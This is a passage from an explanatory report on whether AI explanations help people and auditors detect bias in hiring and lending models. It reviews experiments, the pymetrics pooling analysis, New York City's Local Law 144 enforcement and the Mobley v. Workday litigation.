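Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Binns and colleagues on the same four styles, which found that no style consistently made decisions seem more just than the others did.

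### Accurate information that hides the bias

An explanation can also reassure people by the amount of material it contains. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. Using records of about 20,000 US law graduates, they built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everybody else will pass. It is right 93.7 per cent of the time because nearly everybody passes, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8 per cent of the time.

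The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's predictions in front of them. They saw one of three displays:

- the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system
- all of this plus statistics on the model's accuracy
- all of this plus charts of where the candidate stood on every input, and short profiles of three similar candidates

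The displays were accurate but did not show how the model worked. The charts covered grades and test scores, which the model did not use. The profiles of similar candidates gave their actual exam results, not the model's predictions, so a reader would not see that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

People with the fullest display agreed with the model on 82.6 per cent of candidates, against 69.5 per cent for the others. They also followed 89.3 per cent of its mistakes, against 75.3 per cent. They reported more trust in the model than people with the barest display, and more satisfaction with the explanation than either of the other groups. Of the 28 people with the barest display, 12 wrote that the predictions might have a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other two groups, and nobody in any group worked out the rule.

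On a scale from 1 to 7, people with the most basic display rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, and both other groups rated it at 4.8. The accuracy statistics were enough to raise this rating, but agreement rose only when people also had the charts and profiles.

The study had only 27 or 28 people in each group. Three of its four fairness questions, on gender, bias in general and ethics, showed no significant difference. The fourth, on race, had a p-value of 0.035, which would not be significant after the usual correction for asking four questions. The evidence for differences in agreement and satisfaction is stronger, with p-values of about 0.003 and 0.001. The fullest display added charts and profiles together, so the experiment also cannot show which of them persuaded people.

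No group saw an honest explanation. Race and sex were the model's only inputs, so a feature attribution would have shown that it relied on them, and Correll and colleagues left such information out on purpose. They tested how people react to a selective account, not whether explanation works. But a lender decides what its officers see on their screens, and it could produce a similar display without intending to mislead anybody.

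When Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer, they assumed that a poor explanation makes people less likely to accept a wrong prediction. In this study, however, useless information made people more likely to accept one. If that is typical, unequal explanations could do more damage than the simulation suggested.

### The reader's own bias

People compare a model with their own judgement, which may also be biased. In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) recorded what people decided before they saw any advice. They recruited 140 people for a credit task and 140 for a parole task based on the COMPAS data. Each participant judged ten profiles, saw the AI's recommendation for each and then made a final decision. In the credit task, one version of the AI approved 40 per cent of each sex, and the other approved 60 per cent of men and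 20 per cent of women. Half the participants also saw a chart of how important each input was to the model overall.

The chart had no significant effect on how fair people thought the AI was. It made them override the AI more often in the credit task but not in the parole task. The analysis gives a single figure for both versions of the AI, so the extra overrides may have corrected the biased version's decisions, worsened the fair version's, or both.

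People thought the AI was fairer, and overrode it less, when its approval rates for men and women were close to their own initial rates. Zipperling and colleagues conclude that people judge an AI by whether its gender bias matches theirs, and that a biased person can therefore turn fair recommendations into unfair decisions.

The measure behind this conclusion mixes bias with leniency. For example, a participant who approves four of five men and four of five women would have no gender bias, and neither does the fair AI, which approves two of five in each group. But their approval rates differ by 40 percentage points for both sexes, so the measure puts their match at only 0.6 out of 1. The researchers also used a second measure, which compares only the gaps in approval rates between the sexes. It was related to perceived fairness in the parole task but not in the credit task, and it did not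 predict overriding in either. People who start out with the same approval rates as the AI also tend to have fewer recommendations to override. The study is therefore better evidence that people like advice they already agree with than that they seek out an AI that shares their prejudice.

On the second measure, however, the more a person's initial gap between the sexes differed from the AI's, the further their final decisions were from the AI's level of fairness in both tasks. A bank that corrects bias in its model but not in its officers' decisions may therefore lose part of the correction.

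### After the model is taken away

*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) tests whether explanations can teach people a biased pattern that stays with them. Participants acted as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York, and an AI predicted the lowest price each host would accept. One version of the AI was strongly biased towards lower prices for Black hosts, and the other was nearly unbiased. Some participants also saw the inputs coloured by their Shapley values, so those using the biased version could see when a host's race lowered the predicted price. The analysis covers 459 of the original 678 participants, because the researchers excluded the rest for inattention.

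Explanations made the bids less fair. Without explanations, the typical participant bid 1.1 per cent of the client's budget less for Black hosts, or $2.20 on a budget of $200. With explanations, the gap was 2.3 per cent, or $4.60. The model's bias had a larger effect, with a gap of 0.4 per cent for the nearly unbiased version and 8.2 per cent for the biased one. In a pair of tasks where the listings were almost identical apart from the host's race, the gap was zero without explanations and 3.6 per cent with them.

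Participants then made ten more bids without the AI. Their bids no longer differed significantly between groups, whichever version of the AI they had used and whether or not they had seen explanations. Goyal and colleagues write that the unfairness in this study continued after people lost access to the AI, but the study itself reports the opposite.

That is encouraging, but the test was weak. Wang, Liang and Yin point out that people had seen only ten predictions and had received no feedback on their bids, so they had little reason to adopt the model's pattern. An officer who works with a biased model for years sees far more of its predictions, and may get feedback that seems to confirm the model's pattern.

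The task also gave people a financial reason to follow the biased predictions. Black hosts in the data charged less than white hosts with similar listings, $135 on average against $162. Participants earned more when they bid close to the lowest acceptable price, so using race was profitable. Lenders have the same incentive whenever a protected group has a lower recorded rate of repayment.

In this experiment, as in that of Goyal and colleagues, people's decisions were less biased than the model's predictions. Human review removed less of the model's bias when people saw explanations.

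### Recruiters and bank staff

All these results come from members of the public who spent a short time on an unfamiliar task. It is reasonable to expect a loan officer to do better, because she has training, legal duties and a manager, and may know which colleges are women's colleges or which postcodes are mostly Black.

The largest test of professionals gives little support to this hope. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, equally often whether or not it was biased. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants put their company's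 interests ahead of fairness. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The experiment compared fair with biased advice, so it is evidence about oversight and only indirectly about explanations. It suggests that professional experience alone does not enable people to recognise biased advice, a skill that an explanation would have to supply or strengthen.

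A hiring experiment at the University of Washington, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, found a similar result. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions so they could set the amount of bias, and participants' choices mirrored that bias. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, said that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain, which helps explain why so much of this research is done in the laboratory.

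Working recruiters, unlike laboratory participants, can also choose whether to look at a system's recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares the gender balance of candidates chosen by recruiters, by a recommender system and by the two together. The recruiters decide for each job whether to look, often based on how difficult the job seems and which industry it is in. An explanation can influence their decisions only on the jobs for which they look. If they look mainly when a job is hard to fill, comparing those jobs with the rest would confuse the effect of the advice with the effect of the job.

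The laboratory findings probably apply to professionals better for some outcomes than for others. Professionals also seem to follow biased advice. It is less certain that the findings on noticing proxies apply to them, because noticing a proxy depends on knowledge of colleges, neighbourhoods and job histories that a recruiter or banker may have and the public may not. The size of any effect on approvals is the least certain to be similar, because a few cents' bonus for a correct answer is a weak incentive compared with a sales target or the risk of a lawsuit.

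Explanations were best at revealing bias when gender itself appeared in the chart. A US lender may not use gender in its decisions, so its officers should never see such a chart. They will instead see the applicant's university, postcode or length of credit history, which makes explanations less useful for revealing bias in practice.

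## What an auditor can establish from explanations

A loan officer sees one applicant at a time, but an auditor can examine thousands of decisions and, if the company allows it, run the model herself. She can also measure whether the decisions favour one group without reading any explanations, so explanations are worth her time only if she can learn something from them that she cannot measure directly.

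### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, sorted the claims in 175 articles into seven types and criticised each type. None survives in its general form, though narrower versions of most do:

| Claim about explanations | What survives the criticism |
|---|---|
| They make AI fair | Nothing, until someone specifies which kind of fairness, and for whom |
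| They show whether a model meets a formal standard of fairness | They can show that a model uses a protected attribute, but not that groups get equal outcomes |
| They show where unfairness comes from | They can point to inputs worth investigating, once someone has chosen a standard and defended its assumptions |
| They help developers reduce unfairness | They sometimes do, but developers have to retest the outcomes |
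| They help people judge fairness | They can, if they are accurate and the reader can understand and use them |
| They make people feel fairly treated | Some do, but the feeling is not evidence of fairness |
| They help people correct unfair decisions | There is little evidence that existing methods do |

Explanations do not guarantee that AI is fair, because even a model that everyone can read may be unfair. An auditor can also check approval rates without any explanation.

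Some of the articles treat a low attribution for a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. Deck and colleagues reply that a low attribution is neither sufficient nor necessary for parity. A proxy can carry the bias even when the protected attribute has a low attribution. And if groups differ in, say, average income, a lender may be able to equalise approval rates only by taking group membership into account, so group membership would have a high attribution.

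For the same reason, a developer who uses explanations to make a model ignore a protected attribute can make it less fair. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests in college admissions. Students who can afford coaching and retakes get higher scores, so the same score may predict different college results in different groups. A model that cannot use group membership will tend to apply the majority's pattern to everyone.

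The survey's database search dates from September 2022, before most of the research on language models' written reasoning. The survey's criticisms apply mainly to attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals.

### One explanation for two different models

Suppose two companies each reject a woman and tell her, correctly, that the main reason was having less than three years' experience. At each company, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of each have less than three years' experience. The first company's model rejects all 80. The second company's model rejects the 40 women but only ten of the 40 men, because it also gives points for playing football, which mostly men mention on their CVs.

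Both explanations are accurate, but only the first company applied the same standard to everyone. An auditor could read all 50 of the second company's rejection letters without seeing the word "football", because football helped other applicants get interviews. To find the difference, she would have to compare the rejected women with men who had equally little experience but got an interview.

The same model can also be fair for one job and unfair for another. Three years' experience may be essential for a senior engineer but irrelevant for a trainee. The explanation would be the same for both jobs, so the auditor has to study the work.

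A company can also choose or shape its explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

### Bias in the system and inequality in society

When an explanation reveals a proxy, the auditor still has to work out what needs fixing. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, distinguish socio-technical bias, in which inequality has distorted the data so that they misrepresent people, from societal bias, in which the data accurately reflect an unjust society. Arrest records that overstate offending in one neighbourhood show socio-technical bias, and accurate records of women's lower pay show societal bias. A company can correct socio-technical bias by changing its system, but societal bias calls for changes outside the company.

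Fahimi and her co-authors illustrate this with two fictional cases. In the first, a technology company tells an applicant that it did not invite her to an interview because she has less than three years' experience in the sector, went to an all-female college and has no Java programming experience. The college is an obvious proxy for sex. They classify this as socio-technical bias, since employment law forbids sex discrimination, and suggest adding artificial CVs to balance the training data.

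In the credit case, a bank refuses a loan and gives three reasons: the applicant's oldest checking account is ten years old, they have four credit cards, and they have no property loan. The missing property loan can be a proxy for sex, because past discrimination has left women owning less property. Only a reader who already knows this would notice the proxy. The researchers classify the bias as societal because the input reflects real differences in wealth and lenders regard it as a legitimate sign of reliability.

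The distinction helps an auditor decide whom to hold responsible, but she cannot tell from the explanations which kind of bias she has found. The researchers also judge the hiring system against what the law requires, but the credit system against how property is actually distributed. By the second standard, CVs from a mostly male workforce would also be an accurate record of an unjust world. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear.

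There is also a practical risk that a bank could call a bias societal and leave its model unchanged, when another input might predict repayment equally well and disadvantage women less. In the hiring case, balancing the CVs may not be enough. If recruiters had marked women down, the added CVs would need different labels as well as different names.

### Can tests from outside certify fair reasoning?

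Methods such as LIME and Shapley values often use only a model's inputs and outputs. In their 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard make the stronger claim that such methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". Procedural fairness here means that people with the same relevant inputs get the same kinds of explanation whatever their group. Popoola and Sheppard give two arguments for their claim.

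For any explanation method that relies only on a model's outputs for the inputs an auditor tests, there is a fair model and an unfair model that the method cannot tell apart. An auditor tests only some of the inputs that a model will receive in use. A second model could give the same outputs on all the tested inputs but different outputs on others, and the method would then give the same explanations of both models for the tested inputs.

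This is correct, but the limit comes more from sampling than from explanations. A test of approval rates on the same inputs would also miss the difference. The argument depends on the untested cases because the survey defines fairness in terms of explanations. If two models gave identical explanations to every person, they would be both fair or both unfair by that definition. An auditor can reduce the problem by using real applications and the company's actual decisions instead of a test set that she or the company prepared.

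The other argument, about causes, is that the definition compares the explanations a person would get as a member of each group, but each person appears in only one group in real data. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no auditor can detect a violation without simulating the person as a member of another group, matching people who may differ in other ways, or knowing what causes what.

An auditor testing for indirect bias has to rely on assumptions that may be disputed, as the refused loan applicant's score as a man depended on disputed assumptions about her college and income. Testing for direct bias requires no such assumptions if the auditor can change the input for sex and rerun the model.

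An auditor can therefore prove that a model has a fault, but not that it has none. The violations she finds give a lower bound on the model's unfairness. The survey mistakenly calls this a "lower bound on procedural fairness", which would guarantee a minimum level of fairness.

Popoola and Sheppard say scorecards and other readable models can meet their standard by design. Reading the whole rule solves the sampling problem, because the auditor knows what the model would do with any input. But she still has to decide which of the model's inputs are relevant.

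Two of the survey's citations also need checking against the original papers, because Deck and colleagues describe those papers differently. The survey cites Anders and colleagues (2020) as proving that no method of a certain kind can reliably distinguish fair from unfair models, whereas Deck and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that explanations can be manipulated. The survey cites Begley and colleagues (2020) for the finding that minorities get worse explanations, but Deck and colleagues describe that paper as presenting a method for measuring how much each input contributes to unfairness.

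### Testing the decisions themselves

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. US guidance also asks whether the gap is statistically significant. If the selection rates are s₁ and s₂, the numbers of applicants are n₁ and n₂, and the overall selection rate is p, the usual statistic is

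z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

and a value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. With 100 applicants in each group, z is 2.12, so the gap passes both tests for adverse impact. With 20 in each group, the same rates give 0.95, and chance could easily explain the gap.

Adverse impact is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in qualifications that the job requires. A paired test removes that doubt by using applications that differ in only one characteristic, as researchers did when they changed names on the CVs they gave to language models. Economists have long run such tests on employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such study, in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. They found discrimination against distinctively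 Black names in about 7 per cent of the positions.

Paired applications that differ only in the name will miss a penalty for attending a women's college. Selection rates reflect the effect of every proxy, including those nobody has thought of, but also every legitimate difference between the groups. If an auditor finds a large gap in selection rates but no difference between paired applications, the tool probably does not respond to the name, and she needs to find out which other inputs produce the gap.

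Selection rates can also mislead when an auditor combines different jobs. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two roles:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse role | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Office role | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both roles | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool fails badly in each role but has a perfect ratio overall. Black applicants' good odds for the office job do not help a Black applicant who wants the warehouse job.

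Pooling data across roles can also create a disparity that exists in neither role. Suppose one role accepts 80 per cent of applicants from each group and another accepts 20 per cent. If 80 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants apply for the first role, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 68 and 32 per cent, a ratio of 0.47.

### Four million applications to one vendor

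Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling hid adverse impact in a real hiring tool. Their data came from pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics used game data from at least 50 current employees in the role and from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

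The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Researchers at pymetrics had already published pooled selection rates that met the four-fifths rule. The new study confirmed this, then tested each position separately:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
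| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

If every group applying for those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

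The percentages include only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions for the Black comparison and 883 for the Asian one. They are also corrected for the significant results that hundreds of tests will produce by chance. Without that correction, the figures are 17.6 and 8.5 per cent.

In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave the example of a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, and said this was roughly the pattern the researchers found. The published figures suggest that full reversals were rare, because only 0.5 per cent of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants. The pooled ratio seems to have looked acceptable mainly because most positions passed and outweighed those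 that failed.

The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model, and the games asked for no demographic information. An auditor who looked only at the inputs would have seen no obvious proxy for race.

About 60 per cent of the applicants in the study did not report their race, and the results may not apply to tools that read CVs. The researchers could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well. They therefore do not claim that any employer broke the law.

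They also found that among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, which is more than independent decisions would produce. No audit of a single employer could reveal this pattern. Some employers shared a model, so an applicant could receive an accurate explanation from each of two companies without learning that both had used the same score.

### New York City's audit law

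New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to test the outcomes of automated tools they use for employment decisions. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates about the tool. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias.

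The audits may have the weakness that the pymetrics data exposed. In an example from the city's guidance, a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the example appears to merge all the data into a single calculation, without separating positions or even employers. That method would give the tool with the warehouse and office roles a ratio of 1.0. The researchers recommend that auditors measure every position separately.

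DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". The city department responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When investigators made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, operators routed only three correctly.

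Applicants often do not know that an employer has used one of these tools, and employers have some freedom to decide whether the law covers them, so a low number of complaints does not show that the tools work fairly. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more reviews on its own initiative.

### Mobley v. Workday

ProPublica could test COMPAS from outside because public records showed both the scores and the later arrests. Hiring has no such records, and the lawsuit against Workday, which sells human-resources software, shows how hard it can be to get the data for an outcome test.

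Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He and three other named applicants allege discrimination by age, race, sex and disability. In July 2024, the federal court in San Francisco ruled that they could sue Workday as an agent of the employers, as Strydom (2026) recounts in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*. The court contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet program. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40 makes the decision itself, whereas Workday's tools allegedly take part in the decision by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

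On 16 May 2025, the court conditionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over nationwide (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). To test that claim by comparing selection rates, the applicants would need to know who applied, how old each person was and what the tool recommended.

The applicants have not obtained most of this data. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data because the applicants had not shown that Workday controlled it. She also ruled that legal privilege protects data from the company's own bias tests, since its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (2026). CDF Labor Law (2026) notes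 that Workday's standard contract gives employers ownership of the data. The district judge then asked whether Workday possessed the data because it was on Workday's servers. Strydom reports that the answer in July was again no, because Workday's contracts bar it from freely opening the employers' password-protected accounts.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed the applicants' claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026).

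More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group and to reject the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says that the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causes and did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained do not include it.

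Workday also argues that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most job applications fail with or without such software. Comparing the two groups properly would require rejection rates by age for each group of employers.

As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

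Explanations would not fill this gap in the evidence. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. An accurate explanation of a low rating would list the missing skills. To find out whether older applicants get low ratings more often than equally qualified younger ones, an auditor would still have to compare the two groups' ratings.

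### Finding the cause of a gap

Once an outcome test has found a gap, an explanation can help locate its cause. Suppose the auditor returns to the warehouse role, where the tool recommended 80 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. Their average scores are 0.62 and 0.46. She calculates Shapley values for all 200 people against the same background data. Each person's values add up to that person's score minus the same background average, so the background cancels when she compares the groups:

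difference in average score = sum, over all inputs, of the difference in average attribution.

The gap of 0.16 might consist of 0.10 for distance from the warehouse, 0.04 for gaps in employment and 0.02 for years of experience. The impact ratio of 0.5 would not have shown the auditor which features to examine. In a segregated city, distance from the warehouse is a likely proxy for race.

She still has to test this lead, because the attributions explain average scores and not who passes the cutoff. She should give every applicant the same distance, rerun the model and count again. If it now recommends 66 white and 60 Black applicants, the ratio has risen to 0.91, and distance accounts for most of the disparity. If the ratio barely changes, distance accounts for little of the disparity, and the attribution was misleading.

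The employer might reply that people who live nearby are more punctual. Whether that is true is a much narrower question than whether the tool is fair, and the auditor can check it against attendance records. If the employer removes distance and retrains the model, the auditor has to repeat the outcome test, because another input, such as postcode, may have the same effect.

Bommasani and colleagues report the gaps in pymetrics's recommendations by occupation, but not by the game measurements that produced them. An analysis of this kind on the positions that failed might show whether a few measurements, such as processing speed, caused most of the adverse impact, and whether the vendor could have left them out.

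An explanation can also help someone who has no outcome data. The rejected applicant in Fahimi's hiring case has only a letter, but it lists her all-female college among the reasons for her rejection. In the European Union, she may be able to use the letter to establish a presumption of discrimination, and the company would then have to prove that its system complies with the law. If the company had listed only the two most important reasons and the college had come third, she would have had no evidence to take to court.
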